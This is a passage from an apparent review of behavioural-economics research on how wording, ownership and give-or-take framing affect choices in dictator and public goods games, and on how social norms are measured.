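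The order of the games mattered more. When people played the trust game first, more than twice as many thought of charity in the dictator game. Both players started the trust game with equal amounts, which may have drawn people's attention to the recipient in the dictator game, who started with nothing.

Dictators who associated the game with a situation involving other people gave an average of 38.6 points, compared with 31.1 for the rest. Unexpectedly, those who thought of charity gave no more than those who thought of something like gambling or investing. Participants described their associations after choosing, so some may have looked for a situation that fitted what they had done. But asking beforehand could have influenced their choices, because the question made people more generous in a pilot study.

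Detemple suggests that a title may fail to change behaviour because it doesn't change what people think the game is like. This could help explain why experiments with the same title get different results. It also means that finding no effect of a title doesn't show that people's view of the situation is unimportant.

Other parts of an experiment can act as cues even when the wording stays the same. Ockenfels and Schier (2019), in *Games as frames*, had some people play five stag hunts, in which both players want the same outcome, and others play five trust games, in which the second player gains by betraying the first. Nobody learned how any game turned out. Everyone then predicted how often others had cooperated in a stag hunt. The average guess was 81% among people who had played stag hunts and 59% among those who had been the first player in trust games.

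In a second experiment, people first estimated how others had behaved in one type of game and then played a single game themselves. In the stag hunt, 74% cooperated after thinking about stag hunts and 45% after thinking about trust games. Second players in the trust game also repaid trust more often after thinking about stag hunts (61% versus 37%). They decided what to do if the first player trusted them, so they didn't have to guess anyone's move. Ockenfels and Schier therefore suggest that the earlier games changed preferences as well as beliefs.

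All of this is compatible with norms. A dictator who thinks of charity may also think of what people ought to do for those in need, and Kuang and Bicchieri count such inferences among the ways that wording can change a perceived norm. To separate the effect of associations from that of norms, researchers would need to record both what a description reminds people of and how appropriate they rate each action. If a description changes people's associations and how they play, but not their ratings, the associations must affect play in some other way, perhaps by changing what people expect of others.

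### Guessing what the experimenter wants

Participants may also infer from the wording what the researcher hopes to see, which psychologists and economists call experimenter demand. They face an unfamiliar task set by someone who is paying them, and many want to be helpful. If the instructions call the task the Community Game, participants might reasonably guess that the experimenter hopes for cooperation.

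Experimenter demand can look much like following a norm, because in both cases people give up money to do what someone else seems to want. The two differ in whose opinion matters to the participant, since experimenter demand requires only a guess about what the researcher wants. In the traffic-light tasks described earlier, for example, participants who waited because "the rule is to wait" may have been following a social norm of obeying rules, or they may have been doing what the person who wrote the instructions asked.

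Several results are hard to explain by experimenter demand. In the Swedish experiment, the title barely affected students whose partner's move came from a computer, even though they saw the same titles as the other students and so had the same hint about what the researchers wanted. In Bonn, the community title lowered contributions, but students are unlikely to have thought that the researchers wanted less cooperation in a "community experiment". Krupka and Weber's dictators moved the money in private, so they had no chance to impress the experimenters, although some may still have wanted to help the research succeed.

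A more direct test would be to tell players that a coin toss decided the game's title. Players could then infer nothing about the researcher's wishes from the title, but it could still remind them of situations in which they ought to cooperate. If the title kept its full effect, experimenter demand could not be the reason. Researchers could also state their expectations, telling some players that they expect a lot of cooperation and others that they expect little. If these statements changed behaviour less than the titles did, the much subtler hint in a title could explain only a small part of the framing effect.

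## Does wording matter when nobody else's move is in doubt?

The recipient in a dictator game has no choice to make, so the game tests both of the main explanations of framing effects, expectations and social norms. If dictators respond to wording, expectations about what other players will do can't fully explain framing effects. On Krupka and Weber's account of norms, a description that makes an action look worse should discourage it whether or not anyone else has a decision to make. The norm explanation would therefore lack its most straightforward evidence if dictators ignored the wording.

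If wording changed how dictators play, that would count against the explanation that wording works by changing beliefs about other people's *moves*, but not against guilt aversion, which depends on how much the dictator thinks the recipient expects to receive.

### Dictators who ignored the frame

Goerg and colleagues designed a dictator game to match their graded prisoner's dilemma as closely as possible. In the give version, the dictator holds 200 Talers and can transfer any part to the recipient, who receives double that amount. In the take version, the recipient holds the 200 Talers, the dictator decides how many to take, and the experimenters double whatever remains. If the dictator gives or leaves a third of the money, both players end up with about 133 Talers, the same as two players who each cooperate by a third in the prisoner's dilemma.

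The experiment had 298 participants in Cologne: 106 in the prisoner's dilemma, 96 dictators and 96 recipients. Each person played one version of one game, once. In the prisoner's dilemma, players cooperated more than twice as much in the give version as in the take version. Dictators were about equally generous in both versions. Goerg and colleagues' regression estimates imply that chance would produce such a large gap between the two framing effects less than 2% of the time.

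Expectations followed the same pattern. Players in the prisoner's dilemma expected more cooperation in the give version, but recipients in the dictator game expected similar amounts in both. Goerg and colleagues take this as support for the view that frames change beliefs, not preferences. As in the Bonn experiment, though, people stated their beliefs only after choosing. Dictators thought recipients expected similar amounts in both versions, so guilt aversion would also predict no framing effect in that game.

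In 2013, Dreber, Ellingsen, Johannesson and Rand reported larger experiments, some in a laboratory and some on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They varied the name of the dictator game and the labels on its actions. Goerg and colleagues note that these changes had no significant effect on generosity. *Taking games* lists 479 dictators for this study, probably counting only dictators in the take version, since the same table lists 48 for Goerg and colleagues.

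Kettner and Ceccato (2014), in *Framing Matters in Gender-Paired Dictator Games*, varied where the money started. They gave 195 dictators at the University of Heidelberg two envelopes, one labelled as their own and the other as belonging to another participant. One of the envelopes held ten 50-cent coins and ten metal washers of the same size and weight. Dictators put any ten of these objects in the other participant's envelope and sealed it, so nobody could tell by feel or sound how much money was inside. Recipients got an average of 19.7% of the money when it started in the dictator's envelope and 22.1% when it started in their own, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper's title refers to a more complicated pattern involving the genders of both the dictator and the recipient.

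### Pooling the experiments

Flage's *Taking games* combines the results of 39 experiments, because a small experiment can easily miss a modest effect. The experiments provided 123 average offers, based on 7,262 decisions by dictators. Flage could match 54 take versions with a give version of the same game. Dictators gave recipients an average of 27.5% of the money in the give versions and left them 35.5% in the take versions.

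This difference is 80 cents out of $10. Krupka and Weber found a similar difference, 65 cents, between the standard and bully games. Their experiment is separate evidence because Flage excluded games in which a dictator can both give and take.

Dictators' choices vary a great deal, with a standard deviation of roughly 30 percentage points, and Flage also expresses the effect of the frame as 0.26 standard deviations. If the true effect is that size, an experiment with 48 dictators in each version, as in Cologne, has only about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. An 80% chance requires about 230 dictators in each version.

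This makes it misleading to just count studies for and against. Among the studies Flage lists, 14 found more generosity in the take version, 3 found less and 16 found no significant difference. Reviewers also sometimes classify the same study differently. Capraro and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Swope and colleagues as finding more generosity in the take version, while Flage lists it as finding no significant difference.

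The size of the effect varies too. Flage estimates that about 70% of the variation in results comes from real differences between experiments and the rest from chance. The effect tended to be larger when the recipient was a charity and when players had earned the money before the game. The estimates below are sums of coefficients from Flage's simpler regression and apply to games with ordinary stakes.

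| Type of dictator game | Estimated effect, in standard deviations | Comparisons with this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recipient, unearned money | 0.15 | – |
| Charity as recipient, unearned money | 0.49 | 6 of 54 with a charity |
| Ordinary recipient, earned money | 0.72 | 9 of 54 with earned money |

In the usual laboratory game, with an ordinary recipient and unearned money, the estimated effect is about 4 or 5 percentage points, a little over half the overall average. An experiment the size of the one in Cologne would detect an effect that small only about one time in nine. The estimates for charities and earned money rest on few comparisons, so their exact size is uncertain.

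Some of the overall effect could also come from publication bias, the tendency for significant results to be published more often. Flage checked for this in several ways, including a funnel plot, which sets each result against its precision. The plot is roughly symmetrical, and a formal test of the symmetry found no problem. It would be lopsided if small experiments with disappointing results had stayed unpublished. Flage also used a p-curve, which shows how far the significant results fall below the usual 5% threshold. Most fall well below it, whereas many would be just under it if researchers had kept adjusting their analyses until they reached significance. However, the p-curve covers only about fifteen results.

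A statistical method less affected by publication bias also gave an effect of 0.26, and unpublished experiments showed about the same effect as published ones. So selective publication is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though no test can recover all the experiments that nobody wrote up. Flage did not register an analysis plan in advance, which left more freedom to choose methods after seeing the data.

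The choice of studies doesn't seem to have created the effect either. Flage left out four of the listed studies, including two of the three in which people were less generous in the take version. Players in those two could reciprocate or punish, so they were not ordinary dictator games. The other two omitted studies had found more generosity in the take version.

### Whose money is it?

Most of the take versions Flage pooled also give the money to the recipient at the start, so dictators may leave more because they feel it belongs to someone else.

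Experimenters can also suggest ownership by accident. *Mine or ours* (Bergh and Wichardt, 2022) examines this kind of unintended framing. In *Taking games*, Flage points out that some instructions for the ordinary dictator game tell the dictator that the money is theirs and that they may share it, while others say only that €10 has to be shared, which leaves open whose it is. Two research teams may both think they are running the standard game but give their dictators different ideas about who owns the money. The framing effect could then depend on which "standard" game a researcher compares with the take version.

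In *Charitable giving*, Keser, Kliemt and Späth (2023) tested the effect of ownership without using words such as "give", "take" or "donate". Each of the 239 participants at the University of Göttingen sat in a private cubicle with €10 in coins on the table. A message on the screen said either that the money was for the participant unless they decided otherwise, or that it was for the International Federation of the Red Cross and Red Crescent unless they decided otherwise. Keser and Späth (2021), in an earlier working paper also called *Charitable Giving*, describe this as framing either the participant or the charity as the "owner". Participants then typed in how much to move, took their own share of the coins and left the rest.

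The researchers also varied how much they told participants about the charity beforehand.

| Information about the charity | Donated when the money was for the participant | Donated when the money was for the charity |
|---|---|---|
| Its name and its link to the German Red Cross | 11.6% | 52.9% |
| Also its size and areas of work | 16.5% | 51.4% |
| Also a short film about its principles | 24.6% | 46.9% |

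With the least information, the message raised donations by 41 percentage points, about five times the average effect in Flage's analysis. The gap was 22 points with the most information, mainly because people donated more of the money described as their own. Flage's analysis also includes Keser and Späth's earlier paper, so these unusually large effects probably contributed to the higher estimate for charities.

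The two versions of the message differed in the default as well as the stated owner of the money. Typing "0" left all the money with the stated owner, so participants who accepted the default would donate nothing in one version and everything in the other. Keser and colleagues made everyone wait thirty seconds before moving on, so accepting the default saved no time, but participants may still have treated it as a recommendation.

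The experiments below all changed who was supposed to have the money at the start, but their results differ widely.

| Experiment | What changed at the start | Recipient | Share for the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goerg and colleagues | Who held 200 Talers | Another participant | No significant difference |
| Kettner and Ceccato | Which envelope held the coins | Another participant | 19.7% and 22.1%, no significant difference |
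| Krupka and Weber | Whether the dictator held all or half of the money | Another participant | 24.6% and 31.1% |
| Keser and colleagues | Whom the message said the money was for | A charity | 11.6% and 52.9% with the least information |

The physical position of the money doesn't explain this pattern. Starting the coins in a different envelope changed little in Heidelberg, whereas a sentence more than quadrupled donations in Göttingen even though the money lay in the same place. Kettner and Ceccato suggest that handling the coins may have made their dictators feel that the money was theirs, even when it came from the other person's envelope. Students may also find it easier to accept that money belongs to a charity than to another student who did nothing to earn it. But these experiments differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show which feature made the difference.

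### Why ownership would matter

People may leave more of another person's money because they think taking it is wrong, or because of loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than an equal missed gain. Suppose a dictator minds losing a dollar twice as much as missing out on one. Giving away $3 of their own money then feels as bad as missing out on $6, but leaving $3 of the recipient's money means missing out on only $3. Such a dictator could leave the recipient more in the take version without thinking about right and wrong.

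Flage's results help to separate loss aversion from moral reluctance. The framing effect is larger with earned money, which fits both explanations, since people may feel more attached to money they have earned and also think it worse to take money that someone else has earned. The effect is also larger with charities, which favours moral reluctance. A dictator who gives away $3 loses the same amount whoever gets it, so loss aversion alone does not explain why the frame matters more when the recipient is a charity.

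More direct evidence comes from a 2018 experiment by Korenok, Millner and Razzolini, which Flage describes in *Taking games* but left out of the pooled estimate. Dictators chose between a giving game and a taking game with the same possible payoffs. A large majority chose the giving game, and dictators would give up a substantial part of their money to avoid taking. Loss aversion predicts that anyone who plans to share would choose the taking game, because they could share without losing money of their own. But the result doesn't prove that a social norm influenced the dictators. They may have wanted to avoid others' disapproval, or they may have expected to enjoy giving or feel bad about taking.

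A dislike of taking can't fully explain give and take effects in other games. If it did, players would also cooperate more in the take version of a prisoner's dilemma, but in Cologne they cooperated less than half as much as in the give version. Greater pessimism about the other player could outweigh the dislike of taking there, whereas a dictator has no other player's move to predict.

### Titles, action names and starting ownership

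The evidence that titles affect dictators is weak. Dreber and colleagues found no effect, and their experiments were large enough that small samples are unlikely to be the reason. Together with the Swedish results, this suggests that titles mostly matter when a player has to guess what someone else will do. Norms could still be involved, though. A title such as "Community Game" may remind people that each member of a group should contribute, but that norm gives little guidance on how to divide an experimenter's gift with someone who has no move to make.

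The evidence on whether action names matter depends on which words are used. In *The power of moral words*, Capraro and Vanzo (2019) found that strongly moral words such as "steal" affect dictators' choices, but in the same experiment "take" and "give" did not produce significantly different results. Flage compared experiments that used active words such as "give" and "take" with those that used neutral ones such as "transfer", found no significant difference, and concludes that the choice between them doesn't matter.

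That conclusion is too strong. Only 10 of the 54 comparisons used neutral words, and their estimated framing effect was 0.15 standard deviations smaller, a difference as large as the entire estimated effect in an ordinary dictator game with unearned money. The margin of error runs from about 0.5 smaller to about 0.2 larger, so the data are too imprecise to determine whether the verbs contribute nothing or nearly everything in such games.

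The evidence that starting ownership matters is much better. On average, dictators leave recipients more when the recipient starts with the money, though the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. An account based only on beliefs about other players' moves can't explain this. Guilt aversion still could, if dictators think recipients expect to keep more when the money starts out as theirs.

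The null results are also weaker evidence against the norms explanation than they first appear. Using the ratings from the standard and bully games, Krupka and Weber's formula predicted that average gifts would rise by only about 18 cents out of $10. Dictators' gifts vary so much that an experiment would need more than 4,000 dictators in each version to detect such a small change reliably. None of the experiments described here had nearly that many. Goerg and colleagues mention a 2017 study by Gächter, Gerhards and Nosenzo in which a frame changed what people saw as the norm for fair sharing but not how generous they were in the presence of peers. Such a result could easily occur if the formula is right.

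But the average effect in Flage's analysis is more than four times as large as the 18 cents the formula predicts. Norms may change more in a full taking game than in the bully game, where the recipient starts with only half of the money. Keser and colleagues include such a change in their model by assuming that the norm of giving is stronger when the money is described as the charity's. They based the assumption on Krupka and Weber's ratings and did not ask anyone how acceptable it would be to keep the Red Cross's €10.

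## Can norms be measured well enough to explain behaviour?

Explaining behaviour by a norm is circular if the behaviour is the only evidence for the norm. Suppose people cooperate more when a game is called the Community Game, and a researcher concludes that the title brings a norm of cooperation to mind. If they had cooperated less, as students in Bonn did under a community title, the researcher could have said that the title brings a different norm to mind, so the appeal to norms explains neither result.

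### Norms inferred from behaviour

Görges and Nosenzo (2020), in *Measuring Social Norms in Economics*, use women's employment to illustrate why behaviour alone can't show whether a norm exists. In many countries, women do less paid work than men. A norm that mothers should stay at home could produce this pattern, but so could lower wages or a stronger preference for time with children. Shortly before German reunification, more than 90% of East German women were in the labour force, compared with at most 60% of West German women, and some of this difference remains. The East also has more public childcare, which makes it easier for mothers to work whatever others think of it, so the difference may not reflect different norms, although people often cite it as evidence of them. To find out whether the norm exists, researchers have to ask people what they believe others approve of.

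Some supporters of the norm explanation share this concern. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2020), in *A Theory of Injunctive Norms*, acknowledge the complaint that norms give researchers too many "modeler degrees of freedom", since they can choose a different norm for every game. The usual reply is that researchers measure the norm separately. Krupka and Weber took their ratings from people who never played. If those people had rated the standard and bully games alike, the norm explanation would have failed, whatever the dictators did.

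This answers the charge of circularity, but Kimbrough and Vostroknutov point out that it still allows norms to vary arbitrarily from game to game. They therefore propose a theory that derives the ratings from the payoffs. In this theory, people are dissatisfied with an outcome if other possible outcomes would have paid them more. If utility is simply money, the dissatisfaction of a person who ends up with x dollars is

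sum of max(c − x, 0) over all possible outcomes

where c is what the person would get in each outcome. The most appropriate outcome is the one with the least dissatisfaction in total.

In the standard game, a dictator who keeps all $10 has no dissatisfaction. The recipient gets nothing but could have had anything from $1 to $10, so the total dissatisfaction is 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. If they split the money equally, each could have had $1 to $5 more, which gives 15 each and 30 in total. This is the lowest total of any division, so the equal split is the norm. The theory rescales the totals so that the equal split gets a rating of 1 and keeping everything gets −1. Krupka and Weber's raters also put these two actions at opposite ends, but they rated keeping $6 at only 0.14, while its rating under the theory is 0.92.

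The theory also has trouble explaining framing effects. The bully game has the same 11 possible outcomes as the standard dictator game, so the ratings should be the same too. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov can explain a difference only by adding weights for ownership, which make a loss count for more if the person had a claim to the money. They say researchers must know these weights in advance, from theory or other data. Choosing weights to fit the framing effect would make the explanation circular again, so researchers still need to measure something besides the choices.

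### Do the ratings measure a norm?

Bystanders' ratings are useful only if bystanders and players recognise the same norm. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Dimant and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on this and other possible measurement problems. In a 2015 experiment by Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, ratings of the dictator game were consistent across raters' roles. A 2020 experiment by Schmidt and colleagues found differences when people had previously played the game, but not for everyday situations.

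Raters in the Krupka-Weber method may not be trying to report norms either. They earn a bonus for matching each other's answers, and they could match just as well without thinking about norms, by all choosing whichever answer stands out.

Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2020), in *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms*, made one answer eye-catching by attaching a smiling or frowning face to each of the four possible ratings and enlarging the face for "very socially appropriate". When they paid people to choose the same face as others, without mentioning norms, 88% chose the large one. They then had 773 people rate the actions in the standard dictator game, either with or without faces. The faces had no noticeable effect on ratings of gifts up to half of the money, but they did affect ratings of larger gifts, about which people disagree more. Without the faces, 37% of raters considered giving away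 all $10 very appropriate, compared with 52% with them.

People may therefore rely on other cues when there is no clear norm. In the published version of the paper, *The coordinating power of social norms* (2021), Fallucchi and Nosenzo report on more than 3,000 people and conclude that the method is robust, especially when the norm is clear. According to Charness and colleagues, a second study did not reproduce the distortion. Even if the distortion is real, it affected none of the actions that Krupka and Weber's raters judged differently in the standard and bully games.

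The method's instructions are also inconsistent, because they ask raters whether *they* believe an action is appropriate but pay them for giving the most common answer. König-Kersting (2024), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, tested whether this matters by having 1,228 Americans rate the standard game under six sets of instructions. Three groups were asked for their own view and differed only in whether they were reminded of the bonus with every action, only with the first, or not at all after the initial instructions. A fourth group was asked how most people would rate each action, which removed the inconsistency. The last two groups received no bonus. One gave their own ratings, and the other guessed most people's.

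The average ratings were very similar across all six groups, except that in the first of two experiments, people rated small gifts differently when the instructions were consistent. This difference did not appear in the second experiment.

Many participants misunderstood the task. In the first experiment, only 52% could say afterwards whether they had been asked for their own view or most people's, and only 44% knew what their payment depended on. In the second experiment, participants had to answer both questions correctly before starting. This raised both figures to 69%, but the ratings stayed about the same. König-Kersting suggests that people's own views and their guesses about others may be so similar in this game that it hardly matters which they report. Confusion could distort the ratings more where the two differ.

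The ratings also covered an unusually narrow range, with averages from −0.10 to 0.56, compared with about −0.80 to 0.90 in other studies. König-Kersting suspects this happened because participants saw the actions one at a time in random order instead of in a sorted list. If so, a questionnaire's layout can change the ratings even when the wording of the instructions doesn't. In Krupka and Weber's formula, halving the ratings' range would double the norm weight needed to explain the same choices. Comparing two frames is safer, as long as both groups of raters see the same layout.

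Most tests have found that paying raters makes little difference to their ratings. Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo (2026), in *Incentivizing social norm elicitation*, found an exception. They had 2,512 people in Britain copy strings of letters and numbers, then asked how appropriate it would be to give a bonus to the better performer in each pair. Without payment for matching others' ratings, people who would lose the bonus gave this rule an average rating of 0.63, and people who would win it gave 0.71. With payment, both groups gave it 0.67. Krupka and Weber's raters had no such personal interest because they never played. The students in Camera and colleagues' experiment rated actions they had just chosen between, but payment for matching should have limited any bias.

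An average rating can also hide disagreement about what the norm is. If half of the raters find an action somewhat appropriate and half find it very inappropriate, the average is −0.33, the same as if everyone found it somewhat inappropriate. Charness and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Panizza and colleagues, who let people describe as many norms as they thought existed. Even for the dictator game, people reported four or five on average. A dictator who expects approval from one group may not care that another group disapproves, but the formula uses the same average rating for everyone. Charness and colleagues, who include Krupka, conclude that the Krupka-Weber method gives robust results, particularly when there is one dominant norm.

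### Five ways of asking about the same two games

Most of these tests used only the standard dictator game, so they can't show whether the method correctly measures a difference in norms between two descriptions of a game. *Measuring social norm variation across contexts* (Huffman, Kohno and colleagues, 2025) repeated Krupka and Weber's comparison of the standard and bully games. Its online sample of 751 people resembled the US population in age, sex and political affiliation.

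Each participant rated the 11 actions in one of the two games. One group, the evaluators, gave their own view of how socially appropriate each action was. Two other groups guessed the evaluators' most common rating, and another two used the Krupka-Weber method. In each pair, one group could earn $2 for a correct match and the other could not. The table shows average ratings, calculated from Huffman and colleagues' regression estimates, for the five divisions that leave the dictator with more than half of the money.

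| Method | Bonus for matching | Standard game | Bully game | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own rating (evaluators) | No | −0.25 | −0.68 | 0.43 |
| Guess the evaluators' rating | Yes | −0.28 | −0.64 | 0.36 |
| Guess the evaluators' rating | No | −0.41 | −0.68 | 0.27 |
| Krupka-Weber | Yes | −0.42 | −0.64 | 0.22 |
| Krupka-Weber | No | −0.40 | −0.57 | 0.17 |

With all five methods, people judged taking more harshly than giving when both led to the same division of the money, though ratings for equal splits and more generous divisions did not differ significantly between the games. The paid Krupka-Weber method produced a gap of 0.22, close to the original average of 0.19 over the same five divisions. Only 3 of the 22 individual ratings differed significantly from Krupka and Weber's. This is strong evidence that the difference in ratings is real and not peculiar to the original student raters.

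The size of the difference is less certain, because it was almost twice as large among the evaluators as among people who used the paid Krupka-Weber method. Huffman and colleagues suggest that people who have to guess each other's guesses may play safe by basing their ratings on the payoffs, which are the same in both games. Confusion could also have made the difference smaller. Almost half of those using the Krupka-Weber method got a question about their task wrong on the first try, compared with fewer than 10% of the evaluators. But everyone had to answer correctly before continuing. Krupka and Weber had no such check and got very similar ratings, so confusion is probably not the main reason.

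People using the Krupka-Weber method and the evaluators rated taking almost equally harshly, at −0.64 and −0.68. If the first group had paid too little attention to the difference between the games, they should have been noticeably more lenient about taking. Most of the disagreement was about the standard game, where the evaluators were more lenient towards dictators who gave little. König-Kersting found no such disagreement about the standard game, and the margin of error around the extra 0.21 in the evaluators' gap runs from about 0.02 to 0.39, so their larger gap may be partly due to chance.

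The instructions defined socially appropriate behaviour as what most people agree is correct or ethical, so the evaluators had to consider other people's opinions as well as their own when rating. Huffman and colleagues warn that such ratings may still partly reflect the raters' own morals, especially on subjects where opinions differ.

### Which ratings predict choices best?

Huffman and colleagues also tested how well each set of ratings explains what dictators do, by fitting Krupka and Weber's formula to the choices of the 106 dictators from the 2013 paper. Nobody played the games in the new study, so it replicates the difference in norms but provides no new evidence that this difference predicts behaviour.

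They compared the ratings using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that is lower when a model makes the observed choices more probable. AIC also adds a penalty for each number a model estimates, but the penalty is the same for all four sets of ratings because each model estimates the same two weights. The evaluators' ratings scored best, at 417.8, followed by the paid Krupka-Weber ratings at 419.6, Krupka and Weber's original ratings at 420.9, and the unpaid Krupka-Weber ratings at 422.5. A model in which dictators choose among the 11 actions at random would score about 508.

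These differences are small. The full set of 106 choices is about 2.5 times as probable under the evaluators' ratings as under the paid Krupka-Weber ratings, an improvement of less than 1% per choice. A larger gap between the games did not always improve the fit. People who were paid to guess the evaluators' ratings produced a gap of 0.36, but their ratings fitted slightly worse than the paid Krupka-Weber ratings.

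Still, the size of the gap affects how much of the framing effect norms can explain. With Krupka and Weber's estimated weights, the formula predicts that 19% of dictators will split the money equally in the standard game. Suppose the ratings of all five selfish divisions fall by 0.22 and the other ratings stay the same. Each selfish division is then exp(−1.858 × 0.22) = 0.66 times as likely as before, relative to an equal split, and the predicted share of equal splits rises to 25%. If the ratings fall by 0.43 instead, the share rises to 31%. The actual increase between the two games was 18 percentage points, so the smaller gap would explain about a third of it and the larger gap about two thirds.

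This calculation is rough because it keeps the original weights, which would change if someone re-estimated them with the evaluators' ratings, and because the 18-point increase is very imprecise. But it shows that part of the formula's shortfall in the bully game could come from how researchers measured the norm.

Other evidence favours the Krupka-Weber method. *Measuring Norms* (Bogliacino, Aycinena and Kimbrough, 2023) compared it with two other methods in three dictator games that differed in how much money each player started with. In the method Bicchieri and Xiao introduced in 2009, people first say what they personally think a dictator should do, then are paid to guess how others answered. In the other method, people estimate the full distribution of others' views. The Krupka-Weber ratings predicted dictators' choices best, and in descriptions of everyday situations the method was less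 likely to detect a norm where there was none.

This result is compatible with Huffman and colleagues' findings. Their paid Krupka-Weber ratings also fitted slightly better than guesses about other people's answers. Only the evaluators' direct ratings fitted better than the paid ratings, and Bogliacino and colleagues did not include direct ratings in their comparison.

People may also report views that make them look good, since nobody can pay them for an honest opinion. In another paper called *Measuring Norms* (2022), Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough tested whether this distorts the two-step method. Charness and colleagues report that the effect was small and not statistically significant. Huffman and colleagues expect a greater problem where norms are controversial, unlike the norms for sharing $10.

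### From prediction to cause

Even perfectly measured norms could predict choices without causing them. Suppose people feel the money belongs to the recipient when the recipient starts with $5. That feeling could lead raters to judge taking more harshly and, separately, lead dictators to take less. The ratings would then predict what dictators do even if no dictator cared about anyone's approval. Using separate groups of raters and dictators doesn't solve this, because both groups read about the same starting amounts.

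Görges and Nosenzo conclude that measuring norms is necessary but not sufficient to show that they affect behaviour. Researchers also need an external change in the norm. For framing effects, this means changing what players think others find acceptable while keeping the game's description the same.

For example, experimenters could have every dictator play the standard game with identical instructions. They could truthfully tell a random half that one group of earlier raters judged small gifts harshly, and tell the rest that another group judged them mildly. They would then need to check whether this information changed what dictators thought others would approve of. They would also need to ask what the dictators expected other dictators to do, because hearing about disapproval could change that belief too.

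The experimenters could also give players of the standard and bully games the same information about which divisions others approve of. The difference in behaviour should then shrink if the frame works by changing the perceived norm, but remain if it works through a feeling of ownership.

The traffic-light experiments described earlier come closest to the first of these tests. More people said they would wait as the stated level of disapproval increased, even though the task and the cost of waiting did not change. This is good evidence that perceived disapproval can affect choices. But the task had an explicit rule, and participants answered for several levels of disapproval, which may have suggested that their answers should vary.

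Researchers have also changed perceived norms indirectly. In six studies with 2,671 participants, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) told people that either 20% or 80% of others behaved in a certain way. This changed what participants thought others approved of (the perceived injunctive norm) without rewording the situation. However, this method would be a poor way to separate norms from expectations in a game, because it changes both. The studies also measured intentions, not choices with money at stake.

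A weaker approach is to draw players' attention to a norm without changing it. Plaß, in *Variations in the Two-Step Norm Elicitation Procedure*, had people in Britain divide £2.50 in a dictator game. Before choosing, some answered questions about what they and others considered appropriate, while some answered these questions afterwards. Asking first made no significant difference to how much they shared, although Plaß cites experiments with other games in which it did affect behaviour. Dictators may not need a reminder that sharing is fair, but they might still behave differently if they came to believe others judged small gifts more harshly or mildly.

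None of these experiments tested whether information about norms reduces a framing effect. If such information changed the ratings by 0.22, Krupka and Weber's formula implies that equal splits would rise from 19% to 25%. An experiment would need about 750 dictators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

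## Do giving and taking carry different norms in public goods games?

Krupka and Weber's raters judged dictators more harshly for taking money than for giving too little, even when both led to the same division. If people feel the same way about a shared fund, they should think it worse to withdraw 20 tokens than to contribute none. Krupka and Weber's formula would then predict more cooperation in the take version of a public goods game, because free riders would lose more approval there.

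Dictators tend to leave recipients more in taking games than in giving games, but several experiments have found less cooperation in the take version of public goods games. If people were simply following a norm against taking, they would cooperate more in that version. Supporters of the norm explanation therefore have to show that people judge taking from a fund differently from taking from a person, or that another norm matters more in public goods games.

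### Fewer people match what others contribute

Gächter and colleagues (2017) had 704 students at the University of Nottingham play the game with 20 tokens per person. Before the main game, the students stated how much they would contribute or withdraw for each possible average choice by the other three group members. The researchers called students conditional cooperators if they contributed more when others did, and free riders if they never contributed.

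In 2022, Gächter and colleagues reported the same exercise with 703 Americans online and 696 other students in Nottingham. All three samples had fewer conditional cooperators and more free riders in the take version.

| Participants | Conditional cooperators, give | Conditional cooperators, take | Free riders, give | Free riders, take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Nottingham students | 64% | 42% | 17% | 28% |
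| Americans online | 80% | 67% | 8% | 17% |
| Later Nottingham students | 51% | 34% | 27% | 39% |

Differences in expectations can't easily explain this result, because people stated a choice for every level of contribution by the others. Those choices, together with people's stated expectations, also predicted contributions in a later game, and the most common prediction error was zero. This was true even for 116 students who played five months later.

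Contributions differed too. When the first group of students played a single round, the fund ended with an average of 32.6 tokens in the give version and 23.8 in the take version. When they played 27 rounds with the same partners, the averages were 16.9 and 10.6. With new partners each round, cooperation nearly collapsed in both versions, and the funds shrank to similar sizes.

Misunderstanding accounts for some of the difference between the give and take versions. Among the later Nottingham students, 13% in the give version wrongly thought that a selfish player should contribute more when others do, compared with 5% in the take version. Leaving these students out reduces the gap in conditional cooperators from 17 percentage points to 12. Leaving out everyone who made a mistake about which choice serves a given goal reduces it to 10 points, which is only just statistically significant. Misunderstanding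 might therefore explain about two fifths of the gap in conditional cooperators, but very little of the gap in free riders, which hardly changes when these students are left out.

In the 2017 paper, Gächter and colleagues also suggest that chance differences in who took part could explain why earlier experiments disagree. They simulated 1,000 experiments, each with 60 players per version, by drawing attitudes and expectations at random from those of their real participants. Cooperation was lower in the take version in 70% of the simulations. The other 30% showed no difference or the opposite one.

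The instructions may matter as well as chance. *Give what is required and take only what you need!* (Wyszynski and Bauer, 2023) mentions a proposal that people cooperate more in the take version when instructions stress individual gains, and more in the give version when they stress group benefits. The simulations can't test this because they used data from people who had all read similar instructions.

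### Kindness, blame and punishment

Gächter and colleagues described one version of the game to 185 students and 401 Americans who had not played it. These people rated, on a scale from −100 (very unkind) to 100 (very kind), how kind the other three group members would be if they contributed an average of 0, 10 or 20 tokens. The table shows the ratings implied by the researchers' regression estimates.

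| What the others do | Students, give | Students, take | Americans, give | Americans, take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free ride completely | −48 | −22 | −46 | −26 |
| Cooperate fully | 75 | 53 | 83 | 68 |

People thought it less unkind to empty the fund than to contribute nothing to it. They also thought it less kind to leave the tokens in the fund than to put them there, though among the Americans the second difference fell just short of statistical significance. Another 200 students gave similar ratings after playing the game, and the pattern remained when the researchers left out those who had misunderstood it.

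In *Moral Judgments in Social Dilemmas*, Cubitt, Drouvelis and colleagues (2010) studied how morally bad people think free riding is. They varied how much the others contributed, whether the game involved giving or taking, and whether everyone chose at the same time. In the published version, *Moral judgements in social dilemmas* (2011), they report that people's judgements of a free rider depended strongly on what the others did. People also condemned a free rider more strongly for failing to give than for withdrawing everything.

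These surveys contradict the assumption behind the puzzle. If people find it *less* wrong to take from a fund than to give nothing, Krupka and Weber's formula predicts less cooperation in the take version, as many experiments have found. But the survey questions were about kindness and morality, and respondents had no incentive to report a shared view. Their answers may reflect personal morals rather than what they thought others would approve of.

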